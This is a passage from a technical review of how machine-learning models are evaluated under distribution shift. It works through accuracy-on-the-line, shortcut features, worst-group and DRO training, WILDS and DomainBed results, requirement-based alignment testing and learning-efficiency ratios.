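Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which a line appears. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a point in d dimensions. Under P, the points of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. Under Q, the clouds have standard deviation γσ and centres yμ′, where

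$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$$

Here β is a constant, and Δ is a direction of length 1 drawn at random, independently of the classifier. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx, for some vector of weights θ. The quantity yθᵀx has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖ under P, and the classifier is right when it is positive. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the accuracy under P is therefore Φ(θᵀμ/σ‖θ‖). The same calculation under Q gives

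$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

When the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last fraction is about 1/√d. Dropping it leaves a line with slope α/γ. For α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy under P has 91.9% under Q, and one with 84.1% under P has 75.8% under Q.

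The model also explains the exception with Gaussian noise. Real pictures vary more in some directions than in others, and noise of equal strength in every direction changes that pattern, so the line breaks down. If the noise has the same covariance as the pictures, the line should return. Miller and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They have no theory that predicts which natural shifts will produce a line.

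The assumption most open to doubt is that Δ is unrelated to the classifier. Part of μ may come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label under P but not reliably under Q. In that case, a harmful shift weakens or reverses exactly that part of μ, which a shift in a random direction almost never does.

### Whether a clean line rules out harmful shortcuts

On the optimistic reading, generalisation error is a good guide under many natural shifts. Miller and colleagues argue that if a linear relationship holds for the shifts that matter, choosing the best model for Q amounts to choosing the best one under P. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had earlier reported results that fit this view. It compared nine algorithms, most of them designed to cope with new distributions, on seven image data sets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training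 matched the best results on all seven.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) interpret the same facts differently. They argue that most of these benchmarks contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful, so the benchmarks can't test whether a model relies on one. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, and show that models' accuracies on the two distributions then no longer fall on a line.

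An example with cows and camels shows why. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer on 85% of pictures under both distributions, while the background, grass or sand, gives it on 95% under P and on a share b under Q. A model that follows the background on a random share s of the pictures, and the shape on the rest, has accuracies

$$\mathrm{acc}_P=85\%+10\%\times s,\qquad \mathrm{acc}_Q=85\%+(b-85\%)\times s$$

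If b is 90%, relying more on the background raises accuracy under both P and Q, and the models lie on a rising line. If b is 20%, accuracy under Q falls by 6.5 points for every point gained under P. The models rely on the same shortcut in both cases, but the results reveal it only when b is 20%.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes how such a shortcut can arise in a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube can miss the patients who still need one. For question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that evaluation data sets differ greatly in how well they reveal known shortcuts.

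Teney and colleagues looked for the falling pattern. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy under P tended to have lower accuracy under Q, though the differences under P were small. They then trained more last layers with an extra loss term that pushed them to use different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the trade-off much clearer. Standard architectures trained with well-known methods also showed inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets.

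Earlier studies could easily miss this falling pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained in the ordinary way for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Studies that keep only the models with the best accuracy under P can also miss it, because they discard any model with somewhat lower accuracy under P but higher accuracy under Q.

The clearest inverse patterns on Camelyon17, where accuracy under Q falls as accuracy under P rises, come from last layers that Teney and colleagues deliberately made different, so they don't indicate how often ordinary model selection goes wrong. Teney and colleagues admit that the frequency of inverse patterns is hard to estimate. They also note that methods with extra knowledge of the task beat their own models' best accuracies under both P and Q, so the data doesn't make the trade-off unavoidable.

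Across models, accuracy on a whole data set can also rise with accuracy under P while accuracy on a subset of it falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set. They searched the evaluation data for a subset on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy under P. To avoid a chance result, they used one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation.

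On chest X-rays from a hospital system not included in the training data, the correlation across models was 0.86 for all 71,433 images but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife pictures and 6% of PACS, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles of image. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the examples misclassified most often.

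Wrong labels could produce the same result in a small subset, since a better model contradicts a wrong label more often and is marked wrong each time. They are unlikely to explain it in a subset containing 77% of the X-rays. But the search used the correct answers, and a hospital could not easily recognise the affected patients in advance. The largest reported difference between the X-ray subset and the full collection was in the share of images with a certain group of pleural conditions, which was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. The correlation of 0.86 is still the relevant one for a hospital whose patients resemble the full collection.

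The measurements on the two sides are compatible. Accuracy under P is a good guide for choosing between ordinary image classifiers when the shift resembles one that has already produced a clean line. The line is not evidence that the models ignore shortcuts, because relying on a shortcut that still works raises accuracy on both distributions. Stanford HAI reports the recommendation that researchers prefer benchmarks without a line. This makes sense for testing reliance on shortcuts, but a set of benchmarks chosen this way would exaggerate how often accuracy under P misleads.

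### CLIP and the choice of reference line

Effective robustness assumes that the reference models and the new model learned from the same distribution P. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's examples, by comparing each photograph with a description of each class. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet doesn't estimate its generalisation error, because its training data came from a different distribution.

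The usual calculation does not adjust for whether a model was trained on ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes how researchers plot average accuracy on several ImageNet variants against accuracy on ImageNet, fit a line to models trained on ImageNet, and measure how far CLIP lies above it. A positive result may mean that CLIP handles new distributions well. It may also mean that the reference models do unusually well on ImageNet because they were trained on it.

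Miller and colleagues separated these explanations on CIFAR-10 by adding a second line for ImageNet models that classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10. Two CLIP models lay slightly above the first line, for models trained on CIFAR-10, but below the second. The sign of CLIP's effective robustness therefore depends on the reference models. Suppose the first line predicts 80% accuracy, the second predicts 86%, and a model's actual accuracy is 82%. Its effective robustness is then +2 points relative to the first line and −4 relative to the second.

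Both comparisons are legitimate. The first helps a developer choose between training a model on CIFAR-10 and using CLIP as it is. The second compares CLIP with other models that didn't train on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the training data. Even the zero-shot ImageNet models did worse on the repeated CIFAR-10 test than on the original, so training on P doesn't explain the whole drop.

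Models that are pretrained and then trained on data from P raise the same difficulty. For satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as networks trained from scratch, but for wildlife camera images they followed a different line, which also varied with the weight decay used in training. A published effective robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the reference models and their training data.

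Recent work casts doubt on whether the usual division into P and Q makes sense for zero-shot vision-language models, which, like CLIP, learn from pictures and text. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated their X-ray and picture comparisons with these models. On the subsets where ordinary models had shown negative or weak correlations, the correlations were now positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this doesn't show robustness to shortcuts. Both sets of pictures may be new to the models, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the collections are public.

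*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) raises the second possibility more generally. In the ImageNet era, researchers could test models on a style that the training data lacked, such as sketches. Training sets collected from the web cover so many styles that they may already include sketches. If they do, high accuracy on sketches is weak evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar style.

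A developer who only wants to classify sketches can accept that, provided the test pictures themselves were not in the training data. The developer can compare CLIP's target error directly with an ImageNet model's by testing both on newly collected and labelled sketches, without a reference line.

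## Measuring error when several evaluation distributions are possible

A company that sells a diagnostic model may know that many hospitals will use it, but not which ones. The company then has a set of possible evaluation distributions instead of one Q, and has to decide how to combine the model's errors under them into a single figure.

### Four ways to combine errors

Suppose model 1 has error rates of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 10, 14 and 35% at ten hospitals, while model 2 has an error rate of 12% at all ten.

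| Summary of the ten error rates | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 12% |
| Highest | 35% | 12% |
| 90th percentile (nine of the ten hospitals are at or below it) | 14% | 12% |
| Share of hospitals with an error above 10% | 20% | 100% |

Model 1 is better on the average and on the share of hospitals above the limit, and model 2 is better on the other two measures. The average makes sense for a company that pays the same for a mistake at any hospital. A regulator who has to protect patients at every hospital would look at the highest error. The share above the limit makes sense for a contract that sets a maximum error and gives no credit for going further below it.

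Averaging the errors requires weights, and the weighted average is the error under a mixture of the ten distributions, so choosing the weights means choosing a single Q. For the worst case, we need a list of the distributions that could occur, but no weights. To estimate a quantile for future hospitals, we need a fairly large sample of hospitals. If we draw n hospitals independently, the chance that none of them belongs to the worst tenth is 0.9ⁿ, which is 66% for four hospitals and falls below 5% only with 29. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), which trains models so that a chosen quantile of the error is low, faces this problem with standard image benchmarks. Each benchmark contains only four or six domains (sources of data with their own distributions, such as individual hospitals), so the paper reports average performance on them instead.

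### Worst-case error depends on the set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a set 𝒬 of distributions, which usually contains P and others around it:

$$\min_{h\in H}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;R(h,Q)$$

The answer depends heavily on 𝒬. The table compares two classifiers. The one from the first section errs on 4% of group A and 40% of group B. The one from the section on diagnosing a mismatch is more even, with errors on 7% of group A and 15% of group B. Group B is again 5% of P.

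| Distributions in the set | Original classifier | More even classifier |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Any within a total variation distance of 10 points from P | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Any tenth of the data, chosen only by group | 22% | 11% |
| Any mixture of the two groups | 40% | 15% |
| Any tenth of the data, chosen by the errors themselves | 58% | 74% |

If we choose the worst tenth of the data by group, it contains all of group B and an equal amount of group A, so the original classifier's error there is 22%, halfway between 4% and 40%. If we can choose the tenth by looking at the errors, it contains every mistake. Mistakes make up 5.8% of the data, so the error in that tenth is 58%.

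The fraction α of the data with the most errors has an error rate of R(h, P)/α, capped at 100%. This rate depends only on the generalisation error, so it can't rank classifiers differently. Neither can the total variation set, which adds 10 points to both classifiers' error rates. Both sets make the original classifier look better, although it does far worse on group B. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that very general sets can produce pessimistic models, trained to handle implausible distributions.

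The set of possible evaluation distributions can instead be all mixtures of named groups. The error under a mixture Q is a weighted average of the group errors, so it is highest when Q consists entirely of the group with the highest error. The worst-case risk is therefore the worst-group error.

Worst-group error covers only the groups defined in advance, so it can miss a higher error within part of a group. Group B's 40% could be an average of 10% for one half of the group and 70% for the other. Worst-group error is also hard to measure, because the worst group is often small and has few test examples. Taking the highest of many noisy estimates adds an upward bias. If 20 groups all have a true error of 10% and 100 test examples each, the highest measured error will be about 16% on average.

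### Training for the worst group

To reduce the worst-group error, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group during training. At each step, their method draws an example, raises the weight of its group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence on the network.

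They tested this on three data sets, each with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

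With standard settings, the method did little to improve test accuracy on the worst group in two of the three datasets. Large networks can fit every training example, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and there was little left to reduce. Worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA with either kind of training, and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%.

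The method worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting every training example, either with a far stronger penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. When a network can't fit every example, the group weights determine which groups its training errors fall in. The table gives test errors after they tuned these settings for all three methods. "Equal sampling" draws from every group equally often.

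| Data set | Error | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 3.0% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 36.3% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| CelebA | Average | 5.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 52.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 17.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 33.6% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

Group-robust training cut the worst-group error by 11 to 41 points compared with ordinary training, but raised the average error by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Equal sampling alone produced most of the improvement on the two image datasets.

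Small groups also have larger generalisation gaps. In one network trained on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√n_g to the training loss of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. The term is larger for small groups, so training gives them more weight. Adding it raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

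These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the shortcut in advance, had a group label for every training example, and tested on groups that appeared in the training data.

### How large to make the set

Without named groups, a common choice for 𝒬 is every distribution within some optimal-transport distance r of the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse what r does to the error under one particular Q, where most earlier theory had bounded either the error under P or the worst case over the whole set. If D is the distance between P and Q, their bounds on the excess risk under Q have the form

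$$\text{ordinary training: } L\,D+C_n,\qquad \text{DRO: } L\,\max(D-r,\,0)+C(r)+C'_n$$

L limits how fast the loss can change with distance. C_n and C′_n cover sampling error and the difference between the best achievable risks under P and Q, and C(r) is the penalty for caution, which grows with r. If L is 1 and D is 10, a radius of 4 reduces the shift term from 10 to 6. Radii of 10 and 15 both reduce it to zero, but the penalty is smaller at 10.

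A developer therefore needs some idea of what D is. Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a method that starts from an acceptable loss under P and then minimises how fast the loss can rise above it as Q moves away from P. DRO has the better bound when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, since they can then set r to that size. Robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

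Both conclusions come from comparing upper bounds, and a method with a smaller bound may still have the larger error. Simulations of a stock-ordering problem with two products supported both conclusions, but that problem is very different from image recognition.

### The WILDS benchmark

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets with shifts that occur in real applications, each with a measure chosen to suit its use. The table gives accuracies for five of them, and the last two columns are for the shifted test.

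| Test data | Measure | Comparison without the shift | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Average | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Online comments that mention various demographic groups | Worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Satellite images from later years | Worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
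| Python code from new projects | Average on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

The comparison in the middle column differs from row to row. For satellite images, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of old and new images and tested it on new ones. Both models are therefore tested on the same distribution, and the difference of 16.3 points is due only to the training data. They argue that this is the right comparison in principle, since new data may be harder, but it requires many labelled examples from Q.

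For comments and reviews, the middle column is average accuracy. The difference between that average and the worst-group or 10th-percentile accuracy includes any difference in difficulty, as well as noise. If every reviewer had a true accuracy of 71.9% and wrote 75 test reviews, the measured 10th percentile would still be about 65%, so noise could account for several of the 18 points.

WILDS also doesn't measure how often real shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose data sets with large drops in accuracy and left out others on which a real shift made no appreciable difference.

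They tried group-robust training and two other specialised methods on these data sets. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs from one domain to another. All three helped with the online comments. Group-robust training did best there, but its 70.0% is still far below the 92.2% average. On the other data sets, none of the methods beat ordinary training, except that CORAL gained 1.8 points on wildlife cameras. IRM lowered the wildlife camera score from 31.0 to 15.1.

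The success with comments fits the theory, because the groups in that test also occur in the training data, so lower training error on the worst group can carry over to the test. When the test hospital is new, the method lowers error on the training hospital where error is highest, but the new hospital may be unlike any of the training hospitals.

### Ordinary training in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a test suite they called DomainBed for the comparison of nine algorithms described in the previous section. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and averaged the accuracy over the left-out domains. A fair comparison also needs a rule for choosing each method's settings, since nobody has labelled data from the unseen domain. They tried three such rules, with 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

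| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Labelled examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their version of ordinary training did well because they used a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures. They note that the specialised methods might also improve with these changes.

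The average over seven data sets hides an exception, Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in two classes and two colours. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the shape is right at most 75% of the time. The colour matches the label on 90% of pictures in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the training domains, IRM and ordinary training both had an average accuracy of about 52%. When they used labels from the test domain instead, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could apparently learn to ignore colour, but models that use colour score better on held-out pictures from the training domains.

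*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a later method that did better, averaging 65.4% on Colored MNIST against 52.7% for ordinary training. Accuracy rose from 21.1% to 59.9% in the domain with reversed colours and was about the same in the other two. So specialised training can help a great deal against a shift that reverses a shortcut, but the DomainBed results give no reason to expect much from it on ordinary collections of photographs and drawings.

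### Large shifts between training domains

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that large shifts between the training domains push a learner towards stable predictors, which work in every domain, even if the method isn't designed to find them. They use this to explain why ordinary training performs well.

They begin with a regression. A stable cause z₁ determines y as γz₁ plus noise with variance b. A second variable z₂ is a copy of y plus noise with variance c. Ordinary least squares then gives

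$$\hat y=\frac{c}{b+c}\,\gamma z_1+\frac{b}{b+c}\,z_2$$

The unstable copy z₂ gets half of the weight when b and c are both 1, but only a tenth when b is 1 and c is 9. When domains differ widely in c, some of them have a very noisy z₂, so the learner gives z₂ less weight.

Their main experiment uses Colored MNIST with the reversed domain unseen. When the colour was wrong on 10% of pictures in one training domain and 20% in the other, ordinary training reached 28.3% accuracy on the unseen domain. When they raised the 20% to 50%, its accuracy rose to 49.5%. IRM's accuracy rose even more, from 15.2% to 57.4%.

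The evidence doesn't quite support their explanation. In the regression, several identical domains with c = 9 would give the same stable predictor without any shift between them, because the result depends on how unreliable the copy is overall. The same is true of the colours. If the domains are equally large, colour is right on 85% of the pictures in the first pair, compared with 75% for shape, but on only 70% in the second pair. Even a learner that ignores the division into domains should then come to prefer shape. Zheng and Teng changed only one of the two domains, so the shift and the overall unreliability of colour rose together.

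Zheng and Teng also give a theorem that limits the share of domains on which an estimate can be far from the truth when the shift is large. As stated, it applies to any estimate, including one that is wrong in every domain, so it can't hold in general. The practical advice, to collect training data in which the suspected shortcut often fails, doesn't depend on the theorem. They tested only synthetic data and acknowledge that the degree of shift is usually unknown in real data.

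### A distribution over requirements

All the measures so far use one loss for every distribution. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (October 2026) let the loss differ between distributions. They study AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people want, which is hard to express as a single loss. For example, a self-driving car that imitates human drivers may improve its average loss on wide, empty roads while responding worse to rare hazards. They propose writing down many specific requirements, training the system on some of them, and testing whether it also meets the others.

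In their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, a requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a data distribution D and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable expected loss. One requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations, and another the imitation loss in normal traffic. If 𝒯 is a distribution over requirements, the aim is to minimise the probability that the model violates one drawn from it:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\ell(h,x)>\tau\Big)$$

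A model gains nothing by doing better than a threshold, so smoother imitation can't make up for collisions. More generally, we can average any function L of the expected loss and the threshold. Ordinary PAC learning is the case where 𝒯 always returns the same requirement and L is the expected loss.

For their simplest test, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the squared violation, which is (expected loss − τ)² when the loss is above the threshold and zero otherwise. They want to know the average squared violation over 𝒯 minus the average over the training requirements. This is the generalisation gap again, with requirements in place of examples. The test, for a model fixed beforehand and losses between 0 and 1, works as follows:

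1. Draw N fresh requirements from 𝒯, and k examples for each.
2. Draw N times at random from the training requirements, with replacement, and take k fresh examples each time.
3. Compute the average squared violation in both samples, and subtract.

The result is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\epsilon\right\rceil$$

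For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 8 × 4.382/0.01, rounded up to 3,506, and k is 10. The test therefore needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples, half of them from training requirements. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error in each average to 0.025. Using only ten examples per requirement also biases each average by at most 1/(4k) = 0.025, because squaring a noisy estimate makes violations look larger. Together, the two averages are off by at most 0.1.

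An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse because it applies to squared violations. A model that exceeds every threshold by 30 percentage points has an average squared violation of only 0.09. Suppose two equally weighted requirements limit the error on groups A and B to 10% each. The original two-group classifier has 40% error on B, so its average squared violation is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, and the test might not distinguish it from a classifier that meets both requirements. An accuracy of 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

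Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an estimator whose total number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can improve on that rate. But with the constants in their proof, the estimator would need about four million examples at an accuracy of ε = 0.1, far more than the simple test. It would need fewer than the simple test only when ε is below about 0.0015.

Their pass/fail test is more practical. The evaluator draws n requirements and k examples for each, and accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. With n = 60 and k = 35 (2,100 examples in all), a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 10 points on over a tenth of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good models can also fail. A model whose true loss is exactly at the threshold fails each requirement about half the time, so it would almost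 never pass all 60.

### What the framework leaves open

As with any held-out test, the guarantees cover only a model fixed beforehand. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the main unanswered question is how many training requirements a learner needs before it will satisfy unseen ones.

They do offer a training method, which resembles group-robust training. It repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mixture of requirements and raises the weights of those the model violates, then picks one of the trained models at random for each use. The guarantee covers only the training requirements. It assumes that a single model could meet all requirements with some slack, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for its weights. For 100 requirements and an effective slack of 0.1, the theorem gives about 24,000 rounds as sufficient, and each round trains a new model.

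All the results depend on 𝒯, which someone has to construct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the model under test.

### Whether requirements can be sampled independently

The calculation of 3,506 treats the fresh requirements as independent draws from 𝒯. Developers can ensure this by writing a long list and drawing from it at random, or by running a fixed generator with fresh random numbers each time. The draws are then independent even if many requirements are nearly identical, because the repetition gives their subject more weight in 𝒯. The guarantee holds only for that list or generator. A requirement that nobody wrote down has probability zero, so violating it doesn't affect the result.

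Requirements are not independent if people write a few templates and then produce variants of each. Suppose the 3,506 requirements come from 100 templates, and a model does equally well on all variants of a template. The sample then contains only about 100 independent requirements, so the sampling error for the fresh requirements rises from 0.025 to about 0.15, and the margin for the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.22. The effect on the pass/fail test is larger. If its 60 requirements come from ten templates, a model that badly violates a tenth of all templates has roughly a 35% chance of passing instead of 5%. As with scans of the same patient, developers should count templates rather than variants, and put all variants of a template in either the training set or the test set.

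Independence also fails when testers look at a model's mistakes and write new requirements to expose more of them. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of these requirements that the model violates no longer estimates its violation rate under 𝒯. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that such adaptive generators need a different analysis.

These numbers are hard to reach even when the data has natural domains. If each domain counted as one requirement, only two of the ten WILDS data sets would have at least 3,506 requirements: the one with 120,084 molecular scaffolds and the one with 8,421 code repositories. The tissue slides come from five hospitals, which is too few even for the pass/fail test.

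## Measuring how much a learner gains from data of another distribution

Suppose a hospital has 500 labelled scans of its own and buys 50,000 more from other hospitals. The target error of a model trained on all of them shows how well the model works at this hospital, but not whether the purchase helped.

Geisa and colleagues point out that one learner can beat another on such a task for three reasons. The winner may have started with better assumptions, made better use of the hospital's own scans, or learned more from the scans bought elsewhere. Only the last is transfer, and comparing accuracies can't separate it from the other two.

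### Learning efficiency

Their solution is to compare a learner with itself:

1. Train the learner on a data set **S**, here the hospital's own scans, and measure its error under Q.
2. Train the same learner, with the same settings, on a larger set **S′** that also contains the extra data, and measure its error under Q again.
3. Divide the first error by the second.

The result is the learning efficiency:

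$$\mathrm{LE}_f(\mathbf S,\mathbf S')=\frac{\mathcal E_f(\mathbf S)}{\mathcal E_f(\mathbf S')}$$

𝓔 is the error with two expectations from the first section, so each figure should be an average over several training runs on different samples. A learning efficiency above 1 means the extra data lowered the average error, and a value below 1 means they raised it, which Geisa and colleagues call forgetting. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it applies even if the learner never had a skill to lose.

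In the table, learner A's error falls from 20% to 16% with the bought scans, which is an efficiency of 1.25. Learner B's error stays at 12%, an efficiency of 1, so B is the better model even though it learned nothing from the extra data.

| Training data | Error of learner A | Error of learner B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 24% |
| The hospital's own scans | 20% | 12% |
| Own scans and bought scans | 16% | 12% |

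B does better because it starts with a lower error, as the first row shows. Before seeing any of these scans, it errs on only 24% of cases, perhaps because of earlier training on other images. The hospital's own scans divide A's error by 2.5 and B's by 2, so A makes better use of both kinds of data but still ends up with a higher error. The hospital should use B, and it doesn't need to buy the extra scans.

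When tasks arrive one after another, the ratio is the product of two factors, forward and backward efficiency. Suppose a learner's error on one task is 20% with that task's data alone, 16% when it also has data from earlier tasks, and 18% after it has trained on later tasks too. The forward efficiency is 20/16, or 1.25, and the backward efficiency is 16/18, or 0.89. The overall efficiency is their product, 1.11. The learner gained from the earlier tasks but forgot part of what it had gained when it trained on the later ones.

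### Weak and strong learnability

Suppose a learner has a fixed number n of examples from Q, possibly zero, and can get any number m of examples from elsewhere. Geisa and colleagues call a problem weakly out-of-distribution learnable if some learner almost certainly does better with the extra examples than without them, once m is large enough. In symbols, for every δ > 0 there must be an M such that, for all m ≥ M and all the distributions that the problem allows,

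$$\Pr\big(R(\hat h_{n,m},Q)<R(\hat h_n,Q)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Strong out-of-distribution learnability requires the model to come within any chosen ε of the lowest possible risk:

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat h_{n,m},Q)-R^*<\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

In ordinary learning theory, a weak learner only has to do slightly better than chance. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that any class with a weak learner that works for every input distribution also has a strong one. His method, boosting, trains one model, then a second on a reweighted sample where the first is right only half the time, and a third on examples where the first two disagree. If each model has error at most a, their majority vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³. For a = 40% this is 35%. The vote can serve as the weak learner in another round, and five rounds in total bring the error below 3%.

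Boosting works because the learner can find its own mistakes and train on them. If the training data comes from another distribution, the learner finds the mistakes it makes on that data, which may not be the ones it makes under Q.

Geisa and colleagues use a simple example to prove that the two notions are not equivalent. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 0 up to a threshold z and 1 above it. The training data have z = 0.6. Under Q, z is between 0.7 and 1, and the learner gets no examples from Q. If the learner places its threshold at the largest training input labelled 0, that threshold will be very close to 0.6. Its target error is then about z − 0.6, which is between 10% and 40%. This is lower than the 50% error of random guessing, so the problem is weakly learnable.

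It isn't strongly learnable, because the training data are the same whether z is 0.7 or 0.9. The correct rules for those two cases differ on 20% of inputs, so any model's error rates in the two cases add up to at least 20%, and one of them must be at least 10%, no matter how much data with z = 0.6 the model is trained on.

The same example illustrates the complaint about prior assumptions. A learner that knows the range of z could ignore the data and always put its threshold at 0.85. Its error would never exceed 15%, while the error of the learner that uses the data can reach 40%. But its learning efficiency is 1, while the other learner's is between 1.25 and 5.

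A learning efficiency above 1 doesn't guarantee that the extra data usually help. Suppose z is 0.8 under Q, and the extra data set comes entirely from z = 0.7 or entirely from z = 0.1, with equal probability. The target error is then 10% or 70%. The average is 40%, which gives an efficiency of 1.25 over coin tossing, whose error is 50%. But half the time, the learner would have done better without the data.

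The converse, that weak learning implies an efficiency above 1, holds only under a further condition, although Geisa and colleagues claim that it always holds. For example, if the extra data lower the error by 0.1 points in 99% of training runs and raise it by 20 points in the other 1%, they almost always help but raise the average error.

### Weak points of the ratio

At low error rates, the ratio depends on a few mistakes. Going from two mistakes to one in 1,000 test cases gives an efficiency of 2, the same as going from 400 to 200. If the second model makes no mistakes, the ratio is undefined. Geisa and colleagues also allow users to subtract the lowest achievable error from both error rates first. If that error is 10%, learner A's efficiency becomes 10/6, or 1.67, instead of 1.25. A published efficiency is hard to interpret without both error rates.

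Extra data usually help most when a learner has few examples from Q, so a data set that greatly helps a hospital with 500 scans may barely help one with 50,000. Using the same settings in both runs can distort the measured gain. Settings tuned for 50,500 scans may overfit badly on 500, which raises the error without the extra data and makes those data look more useful than they are.

To measure learning across several tasks, Geisa and colleagues take a weighted average of the efficiencies and count any value above 1 as learning. If the error halves on one task and doubles on another, the efficiencies are 2 and 0.5 and their average is 1.25, which is generous. Averaging the logarithms instead would show no net gain.

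A high efficiency also doesn't mean a model is accurate enough to use. A diagnostic model whose error falls from 60% to 30% has an efficiency of 2, but few hospitals would use a model with a 30% error.

### Transfer exponents

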